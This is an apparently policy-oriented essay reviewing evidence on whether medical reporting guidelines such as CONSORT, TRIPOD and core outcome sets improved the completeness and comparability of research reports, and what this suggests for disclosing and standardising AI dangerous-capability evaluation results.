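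The test may also measure the wrong thing. The International Network distinguishes construct validity (whether a test measures the intended capability) from external validity (whether the results hold outside the test). A model could reliably answer multiple-choice questions about virology and still be little help to someone in a laboratory. The interval for generalized accuracy wouldn't reflect this, because it covers only tasks similar to those in the benchmark.

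Automatic grading can make this worse because, as the International Network points out, it encourages testers to choose capabilities that software can score easily over those they want to measure. For example, software can easily score whether a model retrieved a hidden string, but not whether it stayed undetected in a defended network. A developer can't express that gap as a margin of error around the score, so it should describe in words which parts of the real threat the tasks leave out.

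## Did the guidelines make medical reports more complete?

Researchers have been testing for more than 20 years whether CONSORT, TRIPOD and similar guidelines make medical papers more complete. The answer depends heavily on how journals use the guidelines.

| Measure | What it involves | If an author leaves out a detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | A guideline group makes the checklist available | Nobody has to notice |
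| Endorsement | A journal states its support or recommends the checklist | An editor has grounds to object but may never look |
| Required form | Authors submit a completed checklist, usually with page numbers | The author must leave a blank, give a reason or enter a wrong page number |
| Checking | Someone compares the article with the checklist | The author gets a request for the missing detail before publication |

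### Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT

*CONsolidated Standards Of Reporting Trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) is a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. It covers 50 evaluations of CONSORT, which together included 16,604 trials, and looks at 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details about blinding and a total score.

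Trial reports in endorsing journals were more complete than those in other journals on 25 of the 27 outcomes. Five of these differences were statistically significant at the 1% level, which is stricter than the usual 5%. The table shows four of these five, then two items on which endorsing journals did no better. A ratio of 1.5 means that the share of trials reporting the item was 50% higher in endorsing journals.

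| Item | Ratio | 99% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the researchers concealed upcoming assignments | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 |
| How they chose the sample size | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| Details of the treatment | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Who could take part | 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.62 |

The fifth significant difference was in the total score, which was 0.68 standard deviations higher in endorsing journals.

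The first item in the table, allocation concealment, means that the person enrolling patients can't find out which group the next patient will join. Without it, a doctor could bias the results by steering sicker patients towards one treatment. Even in endorsing journals, only 45% of trials described it adequately, compared with 22% elsewhere.

The gaps were widest for technical details that authors might not think to mention. Authors probably describe the treatment about as well with or without a checklist, because it is the subject of the paper.

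Chance probably doesn't explain the overall pattern. If endorsement made no difference, fewer than one of the 27 outcomes would reach significance at the 1% level on average. But many of the outcomes drew on the same trials, so the 25 favourable results are far from independent.

### Other explanations for the difference

None of the 50 evaluations was an experiment, and fewer than 8% of the publications describing them reported adjusting for other differences between the journals or trials. Endorsing journals may simply attract better-run trials. In an invented example, 60% of reports of well-funded trials describe allocation concealment, compared with 20% of reports of other trials, whichever journal publishes them. If well-funded trials make up 60% of the trials in endorsing journals and 10% of those elsewhere, then 44% of reports in endorsing journals describe it, compared with 24% elsewhere.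 That gap is close to the real one, though endorsement has no effect in the example.

Eleven evaluations avoided this problem by comparing the same journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT. But reporting may have been improving in all journals. If completeness rises everywhere by two percentage points a year, a journal examined three years before endorsement and again three years after will show a 12-point gain. To separate the effect of endorsement from this trend, researchers would also have to measure the change over the same years in journals that didn't endorse CONSORT.

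Some biases could instead make endorsement look less effective than it is. An author may write a paper to CONSORT's standard for one journal, then publish it in another that has never endorsed the guideline. This would raise completeness in the comparison group.

In their shorter account of the review, Turner and colleagues say they counted a journal as an endorser if it had published a supportive editorial, recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors, or required a completed checklist or flow diagram. They had too little information about enforcement to separate these policies. The average therefore combines journals that mentioned CONSORT once with journals that may have rejected papers that lacked a form. The result for scientific background, one of the five significant results, was no longer significant when they left out evaluations that didn't strictly fit their definition.

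Four of the five people who wrote this review had ties to CONSORT, three as its leaders and one as research staff. They disclosed these ties and called the evidence weak in several respects. The review supports the conclusion that endorsement of CONSORT is associated with more complete reporting of some items and may be partly responsible for it.

Reporting was still poor ten years after CONSORT first appeared. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) cites a survey of 616 trials from December 2006, of which 47% did not define the primary outcome and 75% did not report a method of allocation concealment. A single survey can't show how much worse the reports would have been without CONSORT.

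Stronger evidence comes from CONSORT's extension for abstracts. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* describes a study of five general medical journals from 2006 to 2009, in which the average number of items reported per trial abstract rose. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool*, add that completeness increased immediately where journals had an active policy to enforce the guideline. A sudden rise when a policy begins is harder to attribute to a gradual trend or to a journal's general quality. But an abstract is only about a paragraph long, so an editor can check it much more easily than a whole article.

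The link between endorsement and completeness is less clear for other guidelines. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines* cites a systematic review of nine of them that reached no firm conclusion.

### Before and after TRIPOD

Several studies have scored papers on prediction models against the 2015 version of TRIPOD. Heus and colleagues surveyed papers from just before its launch. *TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues, 2020) compared papers from before and after the launch in seven leading general medical journals. *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison for models used in pregnancy and childbirth. Two other studies covered cancer: *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2021) and *Reporting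 Quality of Studies Developing and Validating Melanoma Prediction Models* (Kaiser, Diehl and colleagues, 2022).

| Source | Papers | Published | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heus and colleagues | 146, from 37 clinical fields | Before TRIPOD | Median 44% |
| Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues | 70, from seven leading journals | 2012–14 and 2016–17 | 74% before, 76% after |
| Liu and colleagues | 121, on obstetrics | 2011–15 and 2016–20 | Median 43.9% before, 46.7% after |
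| Dhiman and colleagues | 62, on machine learning in cancer | 2019 | Median 41% |
| Kaiser and colleagues | 42, on melanoma | 1988–2021 | Median 57% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The lower figure for machine-learning papers in 2019 (41%, against 44% before TRIPOD) doesn't show that reporting got worse, because the papers come from different fields and TRIPOD's original items suited regression better than machine learning. The two studies that included papers from 2012 to 2014 also got very different results for the years before TRIPOD, 44% and 74%. Leading general journals may publish fuller reports than specialist ones, although Heus and colleagues found no link between completeness and a journal's impact factor in their sample. One team may also have judged the same wording more strictly than the other.

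Only the two studies that compare papers from before and after TRIPOD provide direct evidence of whether it made a difference. In the leading journals, completeness rose by two percentage points (95% interval −4 to +7), so a large early improvement is unlikely but a small one is possible. Reporting improved on 16 of the individual items, got worse on 17 and stayed the same on three.

The rise in obstetrics was also small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.103 in the results table, although the text gives a much smaller value for the same comparison). Liu and colleagues did notice an apparent rise from 2018 to 2020. A guideline may take years to have an effect, because a team that learns of it when writing up can't report details it never recorded. Papers from 2016 and 2017 may therefore have been too early to show an effect.

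In the leading journals, the 20 later papers that mentioned TRIPOD were no more complete than the 18 that didn't. Kaiser and colleagues did find a difference for melanoma, where papers that claimed to follow TRIPOD scored 75% and the rest 56%. But only three papers made this claim, and authors who choose to follow a guideline may be more careful anyway.

Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues also found that reporting was no more complete in journals that required authors to follow TRIPOD. However, they classified journals by the rules in force when they wrote their study, so some papers may have been submitted before the journal introduced its requirement. This weakens the evidence against requirements. Five papers included a completed checklist and scored 80%, but five are too few to support a conclusion.

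### What a completeness score can hide

These studies give credit for an item only if a paper includes every part of it. Under TRIPOD, a title should name the type of study, the kind of model, the patients and the predicted outcome. A title with three of these details scores zero, the same as a title with one. The item on abstracts has 12 parts, and only 2% of the models that Heus and colleagues examined were reported with all of them. A field's reporting could therefore improve noticeably without much change in its score.

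The overall score also counts every item equally, however much it matters to the reader. In the leading journals, the share of relevant papers that gave the full model specification rose from 27% to 42%, while the share with a complete abstract fell from 16% to 8%. A doctor who wants to use one of the models gains more from the first change than she loses from the second, but the two partly cancel out in the score. These percentages come from a few dozen papers, so chance may explain some of the changes.

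Dhiman and colleagues checked whether papers on machine-learning models for cancer gave readers enough information to apply the model to a new patient. Only ten of the 62 papers did. An audit of capability results could likewise report whether readers can work out the single-attempt success rate, alongside the percentage of checklist items supplied.

### Requiring a completed form

Randomised experiments can deal with the problem of journal quality, because chance decides which manuscripts get the extra help or scrutiny. The largest one discussed here concerns ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments), a 2010 guideline for animal studies. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomised 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE. Half went through the journal's normal process. For the other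 half, the journal told authors to return a form listing the page where they had covered each ARRIVE item. Authors, academic editors and reviewers didn't know about the experiment.

The journal accepted 340 manuscripts from the normal group and 332 from the form group. None met every part of ARRIVE, which was the experiment's main measure. That standard was very hard to meet, so the results for separate parts of the guideline are more informative. Only one of the 38 parts clearly improved. Full details of how the animals were kept appeared in 52% of manuscripts in the normal group and 74% in the form group. The researchers had planned the experiment to detect rises of about 20 percentage points in a single part, so they could have missed smaller gains.

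The journal enforced the requirement loosely. Most authors returned the form, but if they didn't after a second request, the journal let their manuscripts proceed anyway. More importantly, nobody compared the forms with the manuscripts, so a wrong page number would have gone unnoticed.

Other studies have found completed checklists that don't match their articles. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 animal studies from 2018. Eighteen were described as complying with ARRIVE, but none came close. Three papers included a completed checklist, and some of the entries didn't match the text. For example, information on the animals' health and welfare was missing or marked "not relevant".

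Required checklists may work better in some journals. Hair and colleagues cite research on ten Nature journals that began requiring authors to complete a different checklist when they first revised their papers. Reporting improved compared with other journals. The research was not a randomised experiment, so other changes at those journals may have contributed.

### Changing when authors see the checklist

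The results may be poor because authors find the checklist hard to use, especially if several CONSORT extensions apply to their trial. Hopewell and colleagues built WebCONSORT, a website that combined the relevant items into a single list. They tested it in 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but didn't require a completed checklist. Editors sent authors to the site when asking for revisions. The site randomly gave authors either the customised checklist and a tool for making a flow diagram, or the flow-diagram tool alone.

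Authors with the checklist reported 51% of the most important items, and those without it reported 47%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 percentage points lower with the checklist to 10 points higher. The researchers had hoped for a 15-point improvement, which these results make unlikely.

The WebCONSORT researchers had also planned to analyse about 300 trial reports but ended up with 197. They excluded 127 of the 324 manuscripts, mainly because these weren't reports of randomised trials, although the instructions to journals had been clear. In their commentary *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results*, Cobo and González (2016) argue that this unplanned finding deserves its own research, since editorial staff had misidentified around a third of the manuscripts. Almost a quarter of authors also chose the wrong CONSORT extension or missed one that applied, and a checklist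 can't help unless someone knows which version to use.

Barnes and colleagues instead gave people help while they were writing. Their tool, COBWEB, showed a text box for each part of the methods section. Above each box, it displayed the CONSORT item, broken down into the specific details to include, and an example of good reporting. The researchers recruited 41 master's and doctoral students and gave each the protocol of a different real trial. In four hours, each student wrote six parts of the methods section, three with the tool and three without, in a combination chosen at random.

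Sections written with the tool scored 7.1 out of 10 for completeness, compared with 5.0 for those written without it. The 95% interval for the difference was 1.5 to 2.7 points. The gain was largest for describing the trial's design, where scores rose from 2.7 to 8.1. The tool made no clear difference to the parts on blinding and outcomes, where students scored above six without it.

The reports students wrote with the tool also scored higher than the published articles on the same trials (5.4). Few of the students had written up a trial before, so inexperience needn't prevent a complete report if the instructions are specific enough.

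The result may overstate how much the tool would improve reports in a journal. The tool listed much the same details that the researchers later looked for, and the students had little to do but follow it. They had no co-authors to satisfy and no reason to hide an awkward detail. The researchers also counted a detail as reported if a student noted that it was missing from the protocol. The experiment shows that specific prompts help people who want to write a complete report. Similar prompts could help an AI developer's engineers when they set up a test, while they can still record every attempt.

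### Asking reviewers to use the checklist

Journals could ask peer reviewers to look for missing items. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) tested two changes to peer review at a Spanish journal, *Medicina Clínica*: suggesting that reviewers use a reporting guideline, and adding a statistician as a reviewer. The suggestion raised manuscript quality by 0.9 points on the researchers' scale (interval −0.3 to 2.1), and adding a statistician raised it by 5.5 points (interval 4.3 to 6.7).

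More recently, *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* tested a stronger prompt. According to the trial's protocol, *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers*, reviewers received a short explanation of the ten most important and poorly reported CONSORT items and were asked to check for them. The published articles reported 69.3% of these items, compared with 66.6% when reviewers got no reminder. Each group had more than 120 articles, and the interval for the difference ran from −2.6 to 8.0 percentage points, so any improvement was probably small.

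Reviewers are usually unpaid and have other things to judge, such as whether a study's conclusions follow from its results. The reminder gave them more work but made no single reviewer responsible for catching missing details.

### Giving someone the job of checking

*Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) describes a later experiment at *Medicina Clínica*, in which a single senior statistician compared manuscripts with the relevant guidelines and wrote to the authors about whatever was missing. Of the 92 papers, 51 were assigned this extra review and 41 only the usual ones. Each extra review contained about 13 suggestions and took a little over an hour, including reading the paper.

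Quality improved in 43% of the papers with the extra review and 20% of the others. On a five-point scale, the average gain from the extra review was 0.25 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.54. Four papers in the usual-review group received the extra review by mistake, which may have diluted the effect. When the researchers grouped papers by the reviews they actually received, the gain was 0.33 points and the interval excluded zero. That analysis is not fully protected by randomisation, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

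Authors were less willing to follow the statistician's suggestions than those of the ordinary reviewers. Some of the requested changes may have been impossible once the study was finished. An author can still add a confidence interval at that stage, but can't supply a reason for the sample size if there wasn't one when the study was planned.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined the journal's two checklist experiments and found no clear effect across 152 manuscripts. But one experiment tested a suggestion to reviewers and the other tested a dedicated reader, so their average is weak evidence about either intervention.

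*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) came closest to testing the effect of checking alone. The journal *BMJ Open* already required a completed CONSORT form with every trial report. From 24 manuscripts submitted with forms, the researchers randomly chose 12 for an extra check. A doctoral student who knew CONSORT well used each form to find where the manuscript covered eight core items, then judged whether the text contained the required details. If something was missing, he wrote a precise request for it with an example of good reporting, and the editor sent the request to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

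The revised manuscripts he had checked reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 in the others. After adjustment for how complete the manuscripts were at the start, the difference was 1.4 items (interval 0.3 to 2.6). The gain came mainly from items on outcomes, allocation concealment and blinding.

The experiment was small, and the researchers calculated a quarter of the final scores by formula instead of measuring them. Editors rejected three manuscripts from each group after review, so the authors never sent revised versions. The researchers gave each of these manuscripts eight minus its original score, because they considered rejecting a badly reported trial a success for the journal. One person did all the checking, at one journal, and someone who knew CONSORT less well might have found less.

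All 24 manuscripts came with a completed form, but before review they adequately reported an average of only 4.6 of the eight items. Editors also failed to notice that the compulsory form was missing from four other trials, one in seven of those they sent to reviewers during the study.

### What separates the four measures

These experiments can't measure the effect of publishing a guideline, because authors in both groups could already read it. CONSORT may have changed what researchers everywhere consider normal, and comparisons between journals would miss much of that benefit. The TRIPOD studies are better evidence of the effect of publication alone, and they are consistent with at most a small improvement in the first few years.

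Endorsement gives a guideline the journal's authority, but the journal may not tell its peer reviewers about it. *Are Peer Reviewers Encouraged to Use Reporting Guidelines?*, a 2012 survey, found that only 46% of 41 sets of instructions to reviewers mentioned reporting guidelines. An author could easily ignore an endorsed guideline without anyone objecting.

A required form makes authors go through the items, but they still judge their own compliance. Many probably fill it in after finishing the article, when finding a plausible page number is easier than rewriting a paragraph. The form still helps a checker. In the *BMJ Open* experiment, the student used it to see where to look, and when a page number was wrong, he could query that specific entry.

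Checking differs from the other measures because someone other than the author decides whether an item is complete, and an editor who can still reject the paper then asks for the missing details. The reminder experiment suggests that asking busy reviewers to look isn't enough. The best results came when one person was assigned to check the paper and told authors exactly what to add. However, the evidence for checking comes from two small experiments, and the lower end of the *BMJ Open* interval is only about four percentage points, no better than the average gain from WebCONSORT.

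Checking also takes more time. The *BMJ Open* checks covered eight items and took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. At that rate, checking eight items for each of ten tests in a model report would take about two working days, a small expense compared with running the tests. Blanco and colleagues report that some journal editors oppose giving the checks to ordinary reviewers, who might then say less about a study's importance and originality. They suggest using trained specialists or administrative staff instead.

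Better tools could reduce the need for scarce experts. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes COBPeer, a tool that breaks CONSORT items into specific points. After online training, a junior reviewer marks each point as present or absent. The reviewer also compares the trial's main outcome with the one its researchers registered, and a form completed by the author can't replace that check.

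## Did fuller reports make medical results comparable?

Researchers usually compare medical trials in a systematic review, which gathers all the trials on a question. If the trials measured the same thing, reviewers can pool the results in a meta-analysis, which is roughly a weighted average. They can do this without guessing only if each report gives enough detail and the trials are similar enough.

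Suppose three trials test the same painkiller. The first two measure pain after one week, one on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other on a scale from 0 to 10. A reviewer who knows both scales can multiply the second trial's results by ten and pool the two. The third trial uses the 100-point scale but measures pain only after six months. Even with a full report of that trial, a reviewer can't calculate how much pain its patients had after one week.

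Some conversions are less reliable than multiplying by ten. When trials use different questionnaires, reviewers often divide each improvement by the standard deviation of the patients' scores. An improvement of ten points then counts as 0.5 if the standard deviation is 20 but only 0.33 if it is 30, so the same treatment appears weaker in a trial with more varied patients.

Researchers can compare two prediction models by running both on the same patients, if they have everything needed to calculate a risk from each model. Otherwise they have to rely on published performance, which depends partly on the patients each model was tested on. A model that predicts heart disease usually separates high-risk from low-risk people more easily in a group aged 20 to 90 than in one aged 60 to 70.

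### Why the effect is hard to measure

None of the studies discussed here directly measured whether CONSORT or TRIPOD made trials easier to pool or prediction models easier to compare. The studies of completeness scored each paper separately, but a comparison needs at least two papers that report the same details. If 60% of papers report a detail, the chance that two unrelated papers both report it is 36%. If 70% report it, the chance is 49%.

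An experiment would also be difficult to run. A journal can randomly choose which of its manuscripts get an extra check, but a review may cover trials from dozens of journals over several decades, and the experiment wouldn't affect most of those trials.

Even the number of trials that reviewers pool would be a misleading measure of success. If fuller reports show that two trials measured pain at different times, a careful reviewer will stop pooling them, and the review will be more accurate although it combines fewer trials.

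### What stops reviewers from pooling trials

The closest evidence comes from reviews of eye treatments. Saldanha, Lindsley and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome choice and definition in systematic reviews leads to few eligible studies*, examined all 175 completed reviews from Cochrane's eyes and vision group. Of these, 125 included at least two studies, so a meta-analysis was possible in principle, but in 51 of those the reviewers pooled no results for their main outcome.

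| Reason for not pooling the main outcome | Reviews |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than two studies measured it | 21 |
| Fewer than two studies reported any data on it, or any usable data | 2 |
| Studies used inconsistent measurements | 16 |
| Studies measured it at inconsistent times | 9 |
| Patients, treatments or study methods differed too much | Up to 9 |

The last three rows overlap because some reviews failed for several reasons. Only two of the 51 reviews failed because studies had measured the outcome but not reported usable data. In one review of drugs for inflammation after cataract surgery, none of the 48 trials reported the reviewers' chosen outcome, the share of patients with inflammation after one week. All 48 could have followed CONSORT fully and still not reported it, because CONSORT lets researchers choose what to measure and when.

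The figure of two reviews probably understates the effect of poor reporting, because Saldanha and colleagues could count an outcome as measured only if the report mentioned it. Some of the 21 reviews in the first row may have included trials that measured the outcome but didn't report it. The study covers only eye care, but the problem occurs in other fields too. *Assessing the relevance and uptake of core outcome sets* looked at 100 Cochrane reviews from 2019, and in 40 of them the reviewers noted problems from inconsistent outcomes.

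### Outcomes that changed without notice

Some researchers leave out outcomes they planned to measure. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers. For each of the 67 trials, the team compared the published outcomes with those in a protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. If a trial's authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

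The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes not identified as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Fifty-eight trials (87%) had at least one discrepancy that broke CONSORT's rules.

A reviewer can't pool an outcome that the authors left out. If authors tend to leave out disappointing outcomes, pooling the rest exaggerates the treatment's benefit. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of whether changes to the reported outcomes affected statistical significance. In half of the trials, the changes favoured significant results.

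The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters:

- ***The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*** rejected every letter.
- ***The Lancet*** printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days.
- ***Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The BMJ*** put all seven of theirs online, and *The BMJ* formally corrected one trial.

*The New England Journal of Medicine* replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". It also suggested that interested readers could compare the article with the protocol themselves, which took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* regarded registry errors as mainly a matter for the people who run the registry. Both journals said they lacked space for every planned outcome, but the 67 articles left out 367 planned secondary outcomes and added about as many new ones.

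Some of the objections are stronger. Editors at *Annals* argued that early registry entries can be vague or out of date and that researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan. CONSORT allows such changes if the authors declare them, but a vague plan makes it harder to tell what counts as a change. Only 29 of the trials had a public protocol from before they began, so the team often had to use the registry.

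The 87% figure also treats minor and serious discrepancies alike. In a companion paper, also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 teams of researchers. One team had measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years and objected to having each time point counted as a separate outcome. Goldacre's team had counted 21 undeclared outcomes in that trial. Counting each questionnaire once would have given a lower total, but a reviewer needs to know which time points the researchers chose in advance. Otherwise, the researchers could measure an outcome six times and emphasise the most favourable result.

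### Treatments and models that nobody else could use

Reviewers also need to know what treatment the patients received. If one trial finds that exercise relieves back pain and another finds that it doesn't, the results may conflict, or one trial may have tested supervised classes and the other a leaflet.

Hoffmann, Erueti and Glasziou (2013), in *Poor description of non-pharmacological interventions*, examined 137 non-drug treatments in trials that six leading general medical journals published in 2009. Even counting appendices and websites, only 53 (39%) were adequately described. The researchers emailed the trial authors for the missing details, which brought the total to 81 (59%). The descriptions of the other 56 still lacked at least one item on an eight-item checklist.

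Lack of space can't fully explain incomplete descriptions. *The completeness of intervention descriptions in published NIHR HTA funded trials* (Douet, Milne and colleagues, 2013) examined 98 publicly funded British trials published as monographs, which allow far more room than journal articles, and found that 68 were missing part of the intervention description. Another obstacle, according to *Reporting of interventions in randomised trials*, is that a complete description may have to include the materials used in the treatment, or access to them. Similarly, a written summary of an AI scaffold can leave out details that only its code would show.

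In Turner's review, journals that endorsed CONSORT did no better than others at describing treatments. Hoffmann's findings suggest that descriptions were often inadequate everywhere, rather than already good. *Description of complex interventions* found no improvement in such descriptions since 2002. It contrasts this with research on 20,920 trials, which found that reporting of methods such as randomisation had improved over three decades.

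CONSORT has a general item on the treatment, but it evidently wasn't enough. In response, *Better reporting of interventions* (Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues, 2014) introduced TIDieR (Template for Intervention Description and Replication), a separate checklist for describing treatments. Hoffmann's earlier findings show why researchers wanted a more specific checklist, but not whether it worked.

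Prediction models have a similar problem. Even after TRIPOD, most of the relevant papers in leading general journals left out part of the full model, and few of the cancer papers in Dhiman's study gave enough information to use the model on a new patient. Without this information, independent researchers can't test a model on their own patients or compare it with a rival. A web application offers another way to run a model, and Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues found that 37% of the later studies in the leading journals reported one, but entering thousands of patients by hand would be slow.

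Papers reported performance figures much more often than full models. The share reporting calibration rose from 66% before TRIPOD to 87% afterwards, and every later paper reported discrimination. Readers could therefore often see how well two models had performed on different groups of patients, but could not run both on the same group.

### Agreeing on what to measure

The eye reviews suggest that many trials would be easier to pool if researchers agreed in advance on what to measure. A core outcome set is a minimum list of outcomes for all trials of a condition to measure and report, though researchers can add others. Williamson, Altman and colleagues argued in *The COMET (Core Outcome Measures in Effectiveness Trials) Initiative* (2011) that such sets would make trials easier to compare and combine, and leave less room for selective reporting. COMET promotes core outcome sets and keeps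 a database of them.

One of the oldest and best-studied sets is for rheumatoid arthritis, a disease that inflames the joints. In the 1980s, researchers noticed that American and European trials were measuring different outcomes. Some of these barely changed when patients improved, and others duplicated one another. After a conference in 1992 and further meetings of experts, the World Health Organization and an international rheumatology league approved a core set in 1994. It has seven outcomes:

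- the number of tender joints
- the number of swollen joints
- pain
- the doctor's overall assessment
- the patient's overall assessment
- physical disability
- a blood test for inflammation

Trials that last a year or more should also use X-rays to measure joint damage.

*Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years* (Kirkham, Boers and colleagues, 2013) checked how many of 350 trials measured the full set. The table gives the results for some of the main groups.

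| Trials | Up to 1994 | After 1994 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs that slow the disease, under a year | 9 of 33 (27%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Drugs that slow the disease, a year or more | 3 of 12 (25%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| Drugs that relieve symptoms, under a year | 2 of 50 (4%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Rehabilitation, under a year | 0 of 47 (0%) | 1 of 27 (4%) |

The average number of clinical outcomes per trial had stayed at six or seven since 1990, so trials weren't simply measuring more of everything. Researchers' own accounts also suggest the set had an effect. Of 24 drug researchers who measured the full set and knew about it when designing their trials, 21 said it had directly influenced their choice of outcomes. However, only half of the researchers contacted about drug trials replied, and those who used the set may remember its influence more favourably.

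Drug regulators may also deserve some of the credit. *Assessing the impact of a research funder's recommendation* notes that use of the set increased after American regulators endorsed it in 1996 and European regulators in 1998, later reaching 81% of trials. Kirkham and colleagues point out that the regulators' guidance drew on advice from the same organisations that had approved the set, so the two influences are hard to separate.

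These studies measure how many trials used the set, but not whether reviewers could then pool more of them. Kirkham and colleagues accepted several ways of measuring each outcome, and trials still differed in which they used. Two trials could both measure disability but use questionnaires whose results are hard to combine, which is the problem that stopped 16 of the eye reviews. To make results comparable, researchers have to agree on which outcomes to measure and on how and when to measure them.

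Uptake in other fields has been much lower. *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely* (Hughes, Clarke and Williamson, 2021) looked for uptake studies of 337 core outcome sets and found them for only 17. The share of trials that used the full set ranged from 0% for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. Uptake may have been low because researchers did not know about the set or had no reliable way to measure its outcomes, or because patients had too little say in choosing them.

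Knowing about a core outcome set may not be enough to make researchers use it either. *Use of core outcome sets was low in clinical trials* examined 95 trials in major medical journals, of which 93 did not report using a set, although relevant sets existed for 31. A third of the researchers answered a survey, and the most common barrier they reported was their own preference for other outcomes. Researchers have less reason to resist a reporting guideline, because it lets them keep the outcomes they prefer.

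### Disclosure and standardisation in capability tests

A checklist for dangerous-capability evaluations would work like CONSORT. It would show that two developers had used different settings, but both could keep using them. To remove the difference, the developers would have to use the same tests and settings, or readers would need a reliable way to convert one score into the other. The conversions available depend on what differs:

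| What differs | Can readers convert the scores? |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks run | Yes, to the tasks that both developers ran, if both publish results for each task |
| Number of independent attempts | Yes, to the smaller number, if both publish the successes and attempts for each task |
| Token budget | Sometimes, to the smaller budget, if the log shows when each success came |
| Rule for partial credit | Yes, if the developers publish how many attempts reached each grade |
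| Answer format | Not reliably |
| Scaffold | Not without running at least one model again |

Most of these conversions can show what a model would have done with fewer attempts or tokens than it had, but not with more. A regulator may care most about the result with the larger budget.

When AISI raised token budgets, newer models gained more than older ones. Estimating that result from one model's gains could therefore be badly wrong for another model. Someone would have to test the correction on several models before readers could rely on it, and test it again as models changed.

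Developers could instead agree on a common test in advance. Like a core outcome set, it could be a minimum that leaves them free to run other tests. The proposal to report both a fixed score and a best score would work the same way. But agreeing only on a capability, such as "finding software vulnerabilities", would not be enough, just as arthritis trials that all measure disability can still measure it in different ways. Developers would also have to agree on the tasks, scoring, number of attempts, budget and scaffold.

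### Whether disclosure has to come first

Supporters of a checklist can reply that nobody can standardise settings sensibly without knowing which ones vary and how much they matter. The arthritis researchers needed published trials to discover that Americans and Europeans were measuring different things. Settings in AI tests are often harder to find than outcomes in medical trials. Even a badly reported trial usually names the outcomes it gives results for, but most of the AI scores that Ghosh and colleagues examined were reported without at least one basic setting.

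This argument supports starting with disclosure, but it gives little reason to wait until disclosure is complete. The arthritis outcome set dates from 1994, two years before the first version of CONSORT, so researchers standardised their outcomes without a general reporting guideline. Testers also don't have to wait for every developer to publish its settings to learn which ones matter. They can change one setting at a time on the same model, as AISI did with token budgets.

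There is also little evidence that disclosure alone leads to standardisation. CONSORT had existed for more than 20 years by 2019, when 40 of the 100 Cochrane reviews still noted problems from inconsistent outcomes. Fuller reporting may have made the inconsistencies easier to see, but somebody still had to persuade researchers to measure the same outcomes.

Standardising too early is also risky, because people may settle on the wrong test or fail to update it. At a workshop in 2007, experts and patients recognised fatigue as an important outcome in rheumatoid arthritis. By the time of Kirkham's study six years later, the professional organisations had not approved an updated core set, and only four of the 19 trials published since 2007 had reported fatigue. AI tests go out of date much faster, so a shared hacking benchmark might stop distinguishing between the best models within a year.

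Even if developers adopted a common test, they would still need to disclose their settings so that readers could tell whether they had followed it. One team in Kirkham's survey had measured every outcome in the arthritis set but forgot to report one.

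## How a checklist could be made mandatory

A medical journal can refuse to publish a trial report until its authors supply a missing detail. An AI developer publishes its model reports on its own website, so no editor can hold back an incomplete one. The most promising experiments in improving medical reporting relied on authors still needing an editor's approval. Getting the same effect with capability results would require someone outside the company to have something they can withhold from it.

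A regulator could withhold market access from developers that don't complete the checklist. A large customer, such as a government department, could refuse to buy a model without a completed checklist, though this works only if a rival product is nearly as good. An outside evaluator could refuse to endorse a result reported without one, but an evaluator that refuses too often may not get access to the next model. The regulator has the strongest position, because a developer can't switch to a more lenient one without leaving the market.

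The US federal government has so far relied on promises. In late September 2026, executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document that listed voluntary safety measures. One was to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which leaves open which details the auditor will require. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the document signalled no regulation for now, and that outside evaluators were working without uniform rules.

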